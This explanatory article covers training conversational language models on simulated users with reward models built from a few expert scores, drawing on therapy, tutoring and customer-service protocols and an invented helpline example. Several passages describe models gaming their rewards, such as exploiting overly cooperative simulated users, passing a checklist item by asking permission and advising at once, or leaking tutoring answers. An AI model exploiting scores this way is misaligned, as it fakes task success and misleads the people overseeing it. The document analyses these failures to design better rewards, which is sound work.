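# Training reward models from scarce expert data using simulated users

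## The parts of the method and an example protocol

A conversation protocol is a written set of steps and ways of speaking that one participant should follow. Therapists, tutors, customer-service agents and clinicians taking a first history all follow some kind of protocol, and developers now train language models for the same jobs. Usually an expert has to read the whole conversation to tell whether a model followed its protocol, and expert time is scarce. Training with simulated users needs only a small set of expert scores, which developers use to fit or check a reward model, meaning any model that turns a conversation into a score for training. The language model then holds thousands of practice conversations with a simulated user, a second language model that plays the patient, student or customer, and developers train the first model on the scores those conversations receive.

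Training uses a reward model in place of the expert and a simulated user in place of the public. A language model can steadily improve with both substitutes without improving with real people, and its training scores will look much the same whether or not it improves with real people.

### Protocols and fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a conversation followed its protocol. Psychotherapy researchers split it into adherence (whether the therapist did the prescribed steps) and competence (how well the therapist did them). Some add other dimensions, such as the length and frequency of sessions, but *Evaluating Delivery of a CBT-Based Group Intervention for Schoolchildren With Emotional Problems* calls adherence and competence the most common and most important.

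Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a talking treatment that works on the thoughts and habits behind a patient's distress. Trained raters score CBT sessions with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, giving each of eleven skills a score from 0 to 6. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) used the same scale to score and train therapy chatbots. Some of the skills are easy to spot in a transcript, like setting an agenda or assigning homework. Others, such as understanding or guided discovery (leading patients to a conclusion through questions), take judgement. Even a skill that is easy to spot can be done badly. For example, a therapist can set an agenda so quickly that it leaves out the problem the patient came about.

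A tutoring protocol can consist of one rule, that the tutor must not give the answer away. The underlying problem, which education researchers call the assistance dilemma, is that students get stuck with too little help and learn nothing if the tutor does the work for them. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) handles this with an adjustable weight on teaching quality in the score. At a weight of zero, only the student's success on the problem counts, and the paper predicts that the tutor will give many answers away. At a very large weight, only teaching quality counts, and students may solve fewer problems.

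*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) instead uses two hard rules. Everything the tutor states must be correct, and the tutor must not give away the solution, either by stating it or by leaving the student only a trivial last step. Learning was measured by giving a simulated student a fresh variant of the problem with the tutor's words hidden. This measure didn't reward the tutor for telling the answer, but it didn't penalize it either, so the rule was needed to catch it. A tutor trained without the two rules gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, and the student's measured gain was the same as with the rules.

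*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a retail policy for testing customer-service models. To handle a return under this policy, the agent identifies the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. It checks that the order has the status "delivered". It gets the order number, the items and a refund method from the customer, lists what it is about to do, and waits for an explicit yes. The refund may go only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card.

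An agent can put the right amount on the right card without first getting the user's confirmation. Yao and colleagues point out that their automatic check would pass such a conversation, since it only compares the store's final database with the correct one and looks for the required facts in the agent's messages. Because this check measures outcome, fidelity has to be measured separately.

### An invented protocol with five items

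This smaller example protocol makes the later steps easier to follow. The protocol and any scores attached to it are made up.

A telephone line takes calls from people who worry about their drinking. Each call has ten turns, five for the caller and five for the counsellor. The protocol has five items, each scored separately.

| Item | Done (adherence) | Done well (competence) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a topic | The counsellor raises a topic for the call and the caller accepts it | The topic is what the caller actually rang about |
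| Ask permission before advising | A request comes before the first piece of advice | The caller could comfortably have said no |
| Restate what the caller said | At least one reply puts the caller's point in other words | The restatement catches what the caller only half said |
| Ask about safety | The counsellor asks about a danger, such as driving after drinking | The question fits the conversation, and the counsellor follows up the answer |
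| Close with a plan the caller chose | The call ends on a concrete next step that the caller picked | The step is small and definite enough for the caller to do this week |

A general-purpose chatbot would probably do badly here. Macina and colleagues say that language models give answers by default, because their training has mostly rewarded immediate help. If someone types that they want to cut down, the first reply may well be a list of eight tips, which would fail the permission item even if every tip were sound.

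Developers give the simulated caller a profile describing his or her history, traits and hidden facts. One profile for the drinking line might describe a man of 41 who drinks most evenings, wants to cut down for his daughter's sake, and drove home drunk last month. He is instructed to mention the driving only if the counsellor asks, so a counsellor who skips the safety item won't learn about it, even if the call is pleasant.

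### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts and receives a score, and the training procedure makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to supply the correct reply. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of travel booking, where a designer can assign a large reward to a completed booking and a small penalty to each step. A system trained on these scores learns to finish bookings quickly without the designer specifying how.

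On the drinking line, each score is for a rollout, which is one complete conversation between the model and a simulated caller. Suppose a call gets one point for each item done, and the model talks to the 41-year-old four times, scoring 2, 2, 3 and 5. The average is 3. Training makes the replies in the 5-point call more likely and those in the two 2-point calls less likely, and has little effect on those in the 3-point call. This is the idea behind group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm common in this work. Over many callers and many rounds, the model learns to do consistently whatever separates high-scoring calls from low-scoring ones.

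Developers could instead collect transcripts of good counsellors and train the model to imitate them. One objection is that imitation often takes a lot of expert-labelled conversation, and even a large collection can have almost no examples of some situations, as *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) explains.

The more serious objection is that the model's own replies create situations that the transcripts do not contain. If the model mistakenly lectures the caller about liver disease in its second reply, for example, the caller may turn curt. Good counsellors seldom lecture, so their transcripts contain few callers who have just been lectured, and few examples of regaining such a caller's cooperation. The model then has to continue a conversation unlike those it learned from, so its next reply will probably be worse, which takes the call even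 further from the transcripts. Practice conversations do include the model's mistakes and their consequences, and the recoveries that work earn higher scores.

Schatzmann and colleagues describe a related limit on learning from any fixed record. A user who does something unexpected can push the system into a state that the record doesn't cover. The record also shows only what past systems mostly did, so it can't be used to tell whether a different reply would have gone better.

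*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) still recommends imitation as a way to get a system to a reasonable level before practice starts. But Macina and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model to imitate tutoring dialogues makes it somewhat worse at solving the problems itself.

### Four roles

The method has four roles, and a good deal depends on different models or people filling them.

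- The trained model is the language model whose conversational behaviour the developers are changing. On the drinking line it is the counsellor.
- The simulated user plays the caller from a profile.
- The reward model scores the finished call. It may be a judge, which is a general language model that developers prompt with a scoring guide, or a model that they have fitted to expert preferences.
- The outside evaluator tests the result and has had no part in the training. For a protocol that only experts can score, this should be an expert, and preferably several.

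If the same language model plays the caller and scores the call, any phrasing it happens to favour counts twice, because the caller responds more warmly and the score also rises. If the reward model is also used for the final test, a higher score shows only that training raised that score, not whether the score was a good target.

Huang and colleagues provide the clearest example of using a small amount of expert scoring to support a large amount of training. Two licensed CBT practitioners supplied 993 ratings on 116 simulated therapy dialogues of ten turns each. The team compared several candidate judges with those ratings and kept the one whose scores tracked them best. They also dropped two of the eleven skills from the reward because the practitioners agreed too little on how to rate them. They automatically expanded 106 patient profiles into 13,093, then trained on 4,480 tasks drawn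 from that pool, with four rollouts each. The judge scored all 17,920 resulting conversations, roughly 150 for every one that an expert had read, so a mistake in how it applies the scale can affect many training conversations.

A different language model filled each training role, with Qwen3-4B as the therapist, Gemma3-4B as the patient and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. The fourth role, rating the finished model, was less separate. The main raters did not know which conversations came from before or after training, but they were the same two practitioners whose ratings had been used to select the judge. If both favor some style of reply, the judge may favor it too, the model may have learned it, and the two would then rate it highly again. An additional clinician from outside the project also scored the trained model higher, which eases this concern somewhat.

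*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) separated training from final testing more sharply. Training used simulated patients and an automatic rater. In the final test, 32 psychiatrists played the patients, and a separate panel of 15 scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced each one.

### Simulated users before language models

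Dialogue researchers began using simulated users in the late 1990s because reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than live users will sit through. Recorded conversations were also too few, since Schatzmann and colleagues put the usual annotated collection at around a thousand dialogues, at a time when one research group was working with some 10<sup>87</sup> possible dialogue states.

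The first statistical simulators, from 1997, predicted the user's next move from the system's last move alone, so a simulated traveller could fail to keep to one destination. Agenda-based simulators followed in 2007. They give the user a goal and a stack of things still to say, and each turn takes items off the top or adds new ones. Hand-written rules often control the stack, though *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) calls the common label "rule-based" a mistake, since the framework is probabilistic. Neural simulators came next, learning from recorded dialogues and using more of the conversation history. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) is an early example. By 2024, Yao and colleagues could simulate a customer just by giving GPT-4 a paragraph describing one.

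Older simulators sometimes produced better systems. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, trained restaurant-booking systems on six simulators and tested them with paid volunteers. The volunteers reported that systems trained on agenda simulators solved 81% to 91% of their problems, compared with 61% to 82% for systems trained on learned simulators. The learned simulators had covered fewer of the things people ask.

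Researchers also knew early that a system can fit its simulator too closely. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) trained flight-booking systems on three simulators. The system trained on the simplest simulator scored 129.9 with that simulator, ahead of the best hand-written system's 108.2, but 62.9 with a more sophisticated simulator. All the learned systems opened by asking for four pieces of information at once. Real callers would probably have balked, but the simulated callers answered, and the researchers suspected that some of the good scores came from exploiting this cooperativeness. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) reports that language models playing users are also too cooperative, and calls this "benevolence bias".

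## Scoring a conversation against a protocol, and what expert scoring costs

Training starts from a scoring scheme, the rules an expert uses to turn a conversation into numbers. Psychotherapy researchers have written such schemes since at least 1980, to give therapists feedback and to check that the therapists in a clinical trial delivered the treatment under study. Small differences between schemes matter more when training a model than when supervising a therapist, because a supervisor can work around them with common sense, while training moves the model towards whatever scores highly.

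### Items and scales

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) gives each skill a single number. *Cognitive Therapy Scale* (Blackburn, James and colleagues, 2001) describes a revised version in which 0 means the therapist did not do that part of the therapy and 6 means the therapist did it with very high skill. The number therefore covers both adherence (whether the therapist did the step) and competence (how well). This keeps the form short, but a reader who sees a 2 can't tell whether the therapist did half of the step well or all of it badly.

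*Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022) partly separates whether a therapist did something from how well they did it. For each skill, the rater first answers yes/no questions, such as whether the therapist reviewed the patient's action plan, and then gives a score from 0 (not present) to 3 (performed very well). The Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis consists of 60 yes/no items in ten groups of six. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) used it on recorded sessions with people who have serious mental illness.

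Graded scales need anchors, which are written descriptions of the performance that earns a given score. In the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021), a 0 for interpersonal effectiveness describes a therapist who seemed hostile or demeaning, a 2 one who was at times impatient or aloof, and a 4 one with a satisfactory degree of warmth and professionalism. Raters use the odd numbers for performance that falls between two anchors.

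Young and Beck (1980), in *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, complain that some raters ignore the anchors and score by their own standards. The harshest gave a 1 to anything unsatisfactory, and the most generous gave a 5 to a therapist who had merely "tried hard". Young and Beck consider the halo effect even more serious: a rater who thinks the therapist is good tends to score every skill high. A reward model fit to such scores could produce eleven numbers that all measure roughly whether the rater liked the therapist.

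Yes/no items leave less room for both problems, but they reward a behavior just for being present. On the drinking line, a model could learn to ask "may I make a suggestion?" and then make the suggestion in the same reply. It would pass the adherence item on asking permission, even though the caller had no chance to say no.

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing. Its standard scoring system is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). Under the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), the rater gives four global scores from 1 to 5, starting each at 3 and moving up or down. The scores cover partnership, empathy and two aspects of how the counsellor handles talk about change. The rater also tallies particular behaviours, such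 as questions and reflections (statements that give the client's meaning back). Each kind of behaviour counts only once per uninterrupted stretch of speech, so a counsellor can't raise the tally by packing four reflections into one reply.

### Scoring turns or whole conversations

Scoring every turn is attractive for training because it shows which reply deserved the credit. In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) do this for a science tutor that talks with Chinese primary-school children. One part of the reward compares how demanding the tutor's reply and the child's question are, on a six-level scale of thinking skills. Another part checks for surface features, such as analogies and rhetorical questions, that were associated with follow-up questions in their logs.

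A tutor could do well on both in every turn without helping the child make progress, so Wang and colleagues test the finished tutor on whole dialogues. Many protocol items make no sense for a single turn. The drinking-line counsellor should ask about safety once, at a suitable moment, and scoring every turn on this would either penalize nine sensible turns or reward asking repeatedly. Huang and colleagues also scored whole dialogues, because the CTRS is a scale for sessions.

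For long sessions, Moyers and colleagues recommend scoring a random 20-minute segment instead of the whole. That works for habits that run through a session, like empathy, but not for checking whether the counsellor asked about safety, because the question may have come in the unscored part. A ten-turn call is short enough for the expert to read in full.

### Steps that a good counsellor leaves out

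The psychosis scale has a separate code for steps that don't apply. A rater writes 1 for a step the therapist appropriately included, 0 for one wrongly omitted, and 9 for one rightly omitted. Pillai and colleagues then count a 9 as a 1. The MITI has a similar rule for particular cases, since Moyers and colleagues tell raters not to penalize a counsellor whose client never talks about changing. On the original CTRS, by contrast, raters must fill in every item, using a general scale from "poor" to "excellent" when the descriptions don't fit.

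On the drinking line, the permission item has this problem. Suppose the counsellor gives no advice, so there is nothing to ask permission for, and meets two of the other four items. Counting permission as met gives 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Counting it as failed gives 2 out of 5, or 0.4, which is unfair. Leaving it out of the total gives 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

When a human counsellor gives no advice, it seems reasonable for a supervisor to count the item on asking permission first as met. In training, this lets a model earn the point without learning to ask, by never giving advice. Leaving the item out of the total is safer. The model then raises its score by giving advice with permission, unless the call is otherwise perfect, in which case the score stays the same.

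Automatic scorers may also fail to distinguish steps that were rightly left out from steps that were wrongly left out. The manual in Pillai and colleagues' trial schedules social skills training for weeks 7 and 8. Their language-model scorer gave the six social-skills items an average total of 1.3 points in earlier weeks and about 3.2 in those two weeks, which they take as evidence that the scorer works. But under their rule a right omission earns full marks, and leaving the training out of week 3, for example, was presumably right. The low early scores may therefore mean that the scorer only checked whether the step was there.

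### From items to one number

Training usually needs a single score per conversation. Suppose the drinking line has four calls to score. Call A meets all five items. Call B misses only the plan at the end, and call C misses only the safety question. Call D is poor and meets only the restating and safety items.

| Call | Items met | Share of items met | Share, minus 0.5 if safety was missed | Share, but 0 if safety was missed |
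|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The plain share weights every item equally and gives B and C the same score. A designer who thinks that missing a drunk driver is worse than a vague ending can give safety a larger weight. If safety counts *w* and the other items count 1 each, C scores 4/(4 + *w*) and D scores (1 + *w*)/(4 + *w*), so D scores higher than C when *w* is above 3.

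The drinking line uses the penalty rule in the fourth column, under which the calls score 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4. For a yes/no item, this penalty is equivalent to a heavier weight. Asking about safety earns 0.2 as an item and avoids a 0.5 penalty, so it is worth 0.7, or 3.5 times as much as any other item. A penalty has an effect that weights on the items can't reproduce when it applies to an act that isn't on the list, such as recommending a drug.

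A gate, shown in the last column, differs from any choice of weights because it makes the value of every other item depend on one. In a call without the safety question, the other four items earn nothing, so a model can't gain by trading safety for polish. But a model that always omits the safety question gets zero whether the rest of the call is excellent or terrible, so it learns nothing from the comparison. Under the penalty rule, the same two calls would score 0.3 and −0.5, and the model could improve on the other items before it learned to ask the safety question.

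The effect of a penalty depends on the size of the other terms in the score. Huang and colleagues add up the scores for nine CTRS skills, each divided by 6, and subtract 0.1 for each of four safety failures, one of which is failing to address a crisis. They weight every skill at 1, so under the formula as written, one extra CTRS point on one skill adds about 0.17. A therapist model that missed a crisis but paced the session one point better would therefore score higher. Safety violations, as judged by humans, still fell from 0.38 to 0.20 in their training, perhaps because more skilful replies also tend to be safer.

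Penalizing a behavior can also make it more common. Wang and colleagues wanted their tutor to lead children to a key term like "photosynthesis" without saying it first, so they tried penalizing the tutor for using a key term that the child hadn't already used. They tested tutors on 30 questions with a simulated child. The tutor trained with the penalty leaked key terms in 23% of dialogues, compared with 13% for the tutor trained without it. It also brought the child to the concept without leaking a key term less often, on 43% of questions compared with 63%.

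They attribute this to the penalty discouraging scientific vocabulary in general, including words that would have made good hints. The leakage difference is only three dialogues, so it may well be chance. The difference in success is less likely to be chance, since it is about twice the variation they expect between runs. They still subtract half the leakage rate when they rank the finished tutors, which seems a sensible way to treat a failure that matters but makes a poor training signal.

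### PEARL, a tutor trained with a gate

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a mathematics tutor to guide students by asking questions. Its reward model scores each finished dialogue on eight dimensions. Three concern the mathematics: accuracy, completeness and not leaking the answer. The other five cover how much information the tutor gives at once, how well it guides students with questions, whether it gets them to reflect on their own reasoning, how it adapts to them, and how it supports them emotionally.

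If the tutoring was incomplete, all eight scores become zero. Without this rule, a tutor that never got near the solution would earn full marks on leakage for a useless lesson, because it couldn't have given the solution away. Chang and colleagues also don't judge leakage by matching the answer's wording. Explaining a step directly need not count as leakage if the student has made a proper attempt and is still stuck.

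The remaining steps keep any one dimension from taking over:

1. The system averages the criteria within each dimension and rounds the result to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so that trivial differences don't drive training.
2. It takes a little off for length. A score of 0.7 stands for the range from 0.6 to 0.8, and only the part above 0.6 shrinks, by 2% for each turn beyond the shortest complete dialogue in the group. Ten extra turns lower 0.7 to about 0.68, and no number of turns can lower it past 0.6.
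3. It compares eight dialogues about the same problem on each dimension separately, and only then averages across dimensions.

Reinforcement learning without the length rule raised the tutor's scores but lengthened the average dialogue from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. With the full set of steps, dialogues averaged 6.9 rounds, and the tutor's average score of 92.9 from PEARL's own reward model was the highest of all the variants.

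A separate model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave the finished tutor an average score of 84.2 out of 100, up from 69.1 for the model that Chang and colleagues started from. The score for prompting reflection rose from 37.0 to 82.6, and the score for leakage control from 41.1 to 76.5. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, given only a prompt asking for Socratic tutoring, scored 85.7 and 90.4. The evaluator isn't fully independent of the tutor's training. PEARL's reward model learned from 803,000 examples that Gemini-3-Pro had annotated, so it and the evaluator may favor similar responses.

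The blind comparisons by teachers are better evidence. With ties counted as half a win, teachers preferred PEARL to its starting model 66% of the time and to two other tutoring systems 80% and 83% of the time. They preferred it to GPT-5.1 only 43% of the time and to Gemini-3-Flash only 41%. The training clearly improved the dialogues in teachers' judgment, but the students were simulated and nobody measured what children learned. The published comparisons also don't vary the gate, so its contribution is unknown.

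The reward model agreed with two experienced teachers on 82% of 300 pairs of dialogues. Agreement was 94% when the dialogues differed a lot in quality and 69% when they were close. Close pairs tend to become more common during training, because the attempts of the model being trained at the same problem become more alike as it improves.

### What expert scoring costs

Reviewing a therapy session often takes longer than the session itself, according to Pillai and colleagues. They had 318 usable recordings of hour-long sessions. Two supervisors rated 30 of them, including ten that both rated, for a total of 40 ratings. At an hour each, these ratings would take 40 hours and cover less than a tenth of the recordings.

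Researchers have shortened their instruments to save time. CASAA, the addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, developed an older, fuller code for motivational interviewing that needs at least three passes through each recording. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code needs one pass through 20 minutes. CASAA's *MITI code 4.2* notes that this shorter code leaves out the client's talk about change, which the counsellor is trying to produce. *Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025), which describes a simulated patient built for training counsellors, calls even this shorter coding laborious and potentially costly.

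Raters also need training before their scores count. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute session to go through the scales, discuss the anchors, and compare practice ratings. Jafari and colleagues kept the session short because they worried that longer discussion would make the experts conform to each other, so that their agreement would no longer mean much.

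Protecting patients' privacy adds work beyond the scoring itself and limits how the data can be used. Pillai and colleagues needed approval from an ethics board and each patient's consent before recording. They transcribed the audio on their own machines, used software to remove identifying details, and ran only models they could host locally. They did not keep the recordings, so nobody could judge tone of voice, which a few items depend on. They also can't release the transcripts, so no other team can rescore the sessions or use the ratings to fit its own reward model. They plan to publish made-up transcripts in the same format.

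Simulated conversations avoid nearly all of this. Jafari and colleagues wrote their own prompts, used no patient data, and released the responses with every rating. The drawback is that experts spend their time scoring conversations no real person had, and a reward model fitted to those scores may not generalize to the way real callers talk.

### How far experts agree

Inter-rater reliability is how far two experts agree when they score the same conversations independently. Percent agreement is the simplest measure, and it flatters items that nearly everyone passes. Suppose two experts each find a safety question in 90% of calls, and they agree on 90% of calls. Two people guessing at those rates would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

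kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level. Some studies don't correct for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists one by Ouyang and colleagues, in which 40 contractors ranked model replies with a reported agreement of 72% to 77%.

For graded scores, researchers often measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the conversations. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and is negative when they disagree more than they would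 by chance.

Low reliability limits how closely a reward model can match an expert's scores. If raters' errors are random, even a reward model that scored every conversation at its true quality would correlate with a single expert's scores only at the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.52 for an ICC of 0.27. A reward model with a higher correlation has probably learned the expert's personal habits. The test data contain the same noise, so developers may be unable to tell a good reward model from a mediocre one.

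Averaging scores from several experts makes them more reliable. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated answers to questions about diabetes with a single-rater ICC of 0.272, and averaging three of them gave 0.529, as the formula predicts. Reaching 0.75 would take eight or nine clinicians per answer, which is too many for a small budget.

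Averaging also only removes random error, and Jafari and colleagues found something else. Their three psychiatrists scored 360 replies from language models to mental health messages, on eight factors, with a shared rubric. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Disagreement was greater over replies about suicide and self-harm than over replies about ADHD, by a modest 0.14 points on a five-point scale in the case of suicide. (Replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations did slightly worse still.)

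Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply set out the limits of an AI system (alpha = −0.203). One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, and to 96% of the replies that a colleague scored 4. Interviews showed that the strict rater wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which doesn't reflect either rater's standard.

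Jafari and colleagues conclude that better rubrics and more discussion can't fix this, because the experts have different clinical philosophies. That seems only partly right. Both psychiatrists would probably have agreed nearly every time on whether a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI. They disagree about whether a good reply has to include that reminder, and whoever writes the protocol can settle this once, explicitly. A vague five-point factor leaves the decision implicit in 360 averages. But this approach only works for steps that someone can describe, and some of the disagreement over suicide was about how directive a reply should be, which is much harder to turn into a yes/no item.

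Other studies give some support for using narrow items. Pillai and colleagues' two supervisors reached a kappa of 0.71 on the yes/no psychosis scale. When three mental health experts in the same project chose the clearer of two pieces of written feedback, average kappa was −0.02, although the two pieces were often of similar quality. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two patient actors each completed ten medical scenarios. Items specific to the case, such as history taking and warning signs, ranked doctors and AI systems consistently, while broad ratings, such as how clearly information was explained, had poor reliability.

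Skills that are easy to spot aren't always scored more reliably. In Huang and colleagues' ratings, alpha was 0.70 for homework, which is easy to spot, but 0.72 for pacing, which takes judgement, and only 0.46 for setting an agenda. The two skills they left out of the reward were evidently guided discovery (0.23) and applying CBT techniques (0.35). Young and Beck call guided discovery one of the most basic strategies of an effective cognitive therapist. Leaving it out reduces noise in the reward, but the reward then doesn't directly train the model in a central part of the therapy.

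Developers can't rely on published figures for inter-rater reliability, so they have to measure agreement among their own raters on their own conversations. *The quality of research exploring in session measures of CBT competence* cites an earlier systematic review which found that researchers seldom report inter-rater reliability for the cognitive therapy scales, and that the results vary when they do.

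### Spending a small budget

Suppose the drinking line has two experts with a combined 60 hours available. Huang and colleagues estimate that a ten-turn dialogue corresponds to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy, so a reasonable guess is that an expert would take 15 minutes to read and score one.

| Task | Working | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the scoring guide and try it out | 2 experts × 4 hours | 8 |
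| Calibrate on practice calls | 2 experts × 1.5 hours | 3 |
| Score 120 calls, 40 of them by both experts | 160 readings × 15 minutes | 40 |
| Discuss disagreements and revise the guide | 2 experts × 2 hours | 4 |
| Score calls from the model late in training | 20 readings × 15 minutes | 5 |
| Total | | 60 |

At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, 800 item scores before training begins and another 100 later cost $9,000 in total.

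The 120 calls should vary a lot in quality. Huang and colleagues had seven language models play the therapist to get this variation. The drinking line could take 30 calls each from an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot with the protocol in its prompt, a strong model with worked examples, and a strong model told to skip one or two particular items. The last group is valuable because it includes calls like C, which are pleasant and competent but have one serious omission. Without them, a reward model could score well just by detecting good manners.

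Measuring agreement also requires bad calls. Suppose the experts' true kappa on the safety item is 0.7 and both score the same 40 calls. The 95% margin on the estimated kappa is roughly ±0.22 if half of the calls fail the item, but about ±0.39 if only four do, which is too wide to tell whether the experts agree almost perfectly or hardly at all. The diabetes study shows a similar effect for graded scores. The ICC was 0.272 over all answers, but 0.154 among the chatbot's answers and 0.045 among the clinicians', probably because the answers within each group were closer in quality.

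How many calls both experts should score depends on how well they agree, which nobody knows at the start. With 160 readings, the team could cover 160 calls once or 80 calls twice. A reward model usually learns more from more calls, provided the scores are fairly reliable. It therefore makes sense for both experts to score 20 calls, fix the items on which they differ, and then both score 20 new calls to check the fix. If the guide changes much, the margin on the second 20 is wider than the one above, and the first 20 need scoring again. Pillai and colleagues had both supervisors rate a third of their sessions, the same proportion as here. That gave 600 pairs of item scores, which was enough to measure agreement on the scale as a whole, but each item had pairs from only ten sessions.

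Jafari and colleagues advise asking experts to state their clinical approach before they begin, and computing reliability for each dimension before deciding how to combine the raters' scores. For the drinking line, this means keeping both experts' original scores next to any score they later agree on. If the two still disagree about whether a quick "you're not driving tonight, are you?" counts as asking about safety, the 0.5 penalty depends on whose judgment is used, and the team should settle the question before the model has thousands of calls in which to find the easiest phrasing that passes.

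## Building a reward model from a small set of expert scores

The drinking line's two experts have scored 120 calls on five items. Training will produce thousands more calls, which the reward model has to score without the experts. Developers can fit a model to the experts' preferences, build comparison pairs from existing labels, prompt a general language model with the scoring guide, or reward the trained model for choosing the strategy an expert would have chosen. The right choice depends mostly on how many labels a team has and whether its experts can explain what they want.

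### Fitting a model to expert preferences

Experts who score the same call differently may still agree that it was better than some other call. Asking which of two conversations is better keeps that shared judgment and drops the difference in standards. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every conversation a score *r* and assumes that the gap between two scores sets the probability that an expert prefers one to the other:

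P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Two calls with equal scores are equally likely to win. A gap of 0.8 gives the higher-scoring call a 69% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

To fit the scores, developers usually take a pretrained language model, change it to output a single number instead of the next word, and adjust it to make the experts' choices as likely as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the expert's choice. Suppose the model scores call A, which meets every item, at 1.2, and call C, which misses the safety question, at 0.4. If the expert preferred A, the loss is 0.37 and the adjustment widens the gap slightly. If the expert preferred C, the loss is 1.17 and the adjustment narrows the gap, about twice as strongly.

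Only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 5 to both leaves that difference unchanged, so a score of 1.2 doesn't by itself mean that a call was acceptable. That is fine for GRPO, which compares rollouts from the same starting point, but a team that wants a pass mark has to set it separately.

The 120 scored calls make 7,140 possible pairs, and the team can derive most of the preferences from the item scores without more expert time. But that number overstates how much data the team has, because all the pairs come from the same 120 calls. A large model can fit them by learning any feature that correlates with high scores, such as length. By comparison, the PEARL tutor's reward model learned from 803,000 examples. A small team would do better to start with a reward model already trained on general human preferences and fine-tune it on its own pairs.

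The main advantage of a preference model is that it can learn from examples what experts can't easily write down as scoring criteria, such as how directive a reply to a suicidal person should be. But it returns a single number without reasons, so the team can't tell whether a call lost points for missing the safety question or for sounding cold. Long training against a preference model can also make the conversations worse while the score still rises, which a later section covers.

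### Making comparison pairs from step labels

Customer-service companies often record which step of a procedure an agent is carrying out at each point in a conversation. In *Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan (2023) turned such records into comparison pairs without asking people to make the comparisons. Their main dataset had about 10,000 conversations between customers and agents who had to follow company guidelines. They split each conversation into blocks at the recorded actions. For a given step, such as verifying the customer's identity, they treated a block from that step as preferred and a block from a different step as rejected.

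They fitted a small language model, ComplianceScorer, to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Given the name of a step and a block of conversation, it scores how well the block carries out the step. They then used the scorer to train an equally small agent model, which talked to a simulated customer for three exchanges at a time. They sorted the resulting blocks into five bands by score and taught the agent what text in each band looks like, so that they could later ask it for text in the top band.

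When the agent had to predict the next step, this training barely changed its average compliance score, which was 0.68 before and 0.67 after. When the researchers supplied the correct next step, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.87, matching that of the human agents in the dataset. On a second dataset with simpler procedures, the score rose from 0.85 to 0.89 even when the agent predicted the steps.

Three annotators with access to the full guidelines also judged 100 outputs from each system as compliant or not.

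| Source of the replies | ComplianceScorer | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Agent before reinforcement learning | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Agent after reinforcement learning | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Human agents | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The annotators saw an improvement but still rated the trained agent well below the human agents, while ComplianceScorer rated the two equally. ComplianceScorer's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the annotators' scores, between 0.21 and 0.41 depending on the system.

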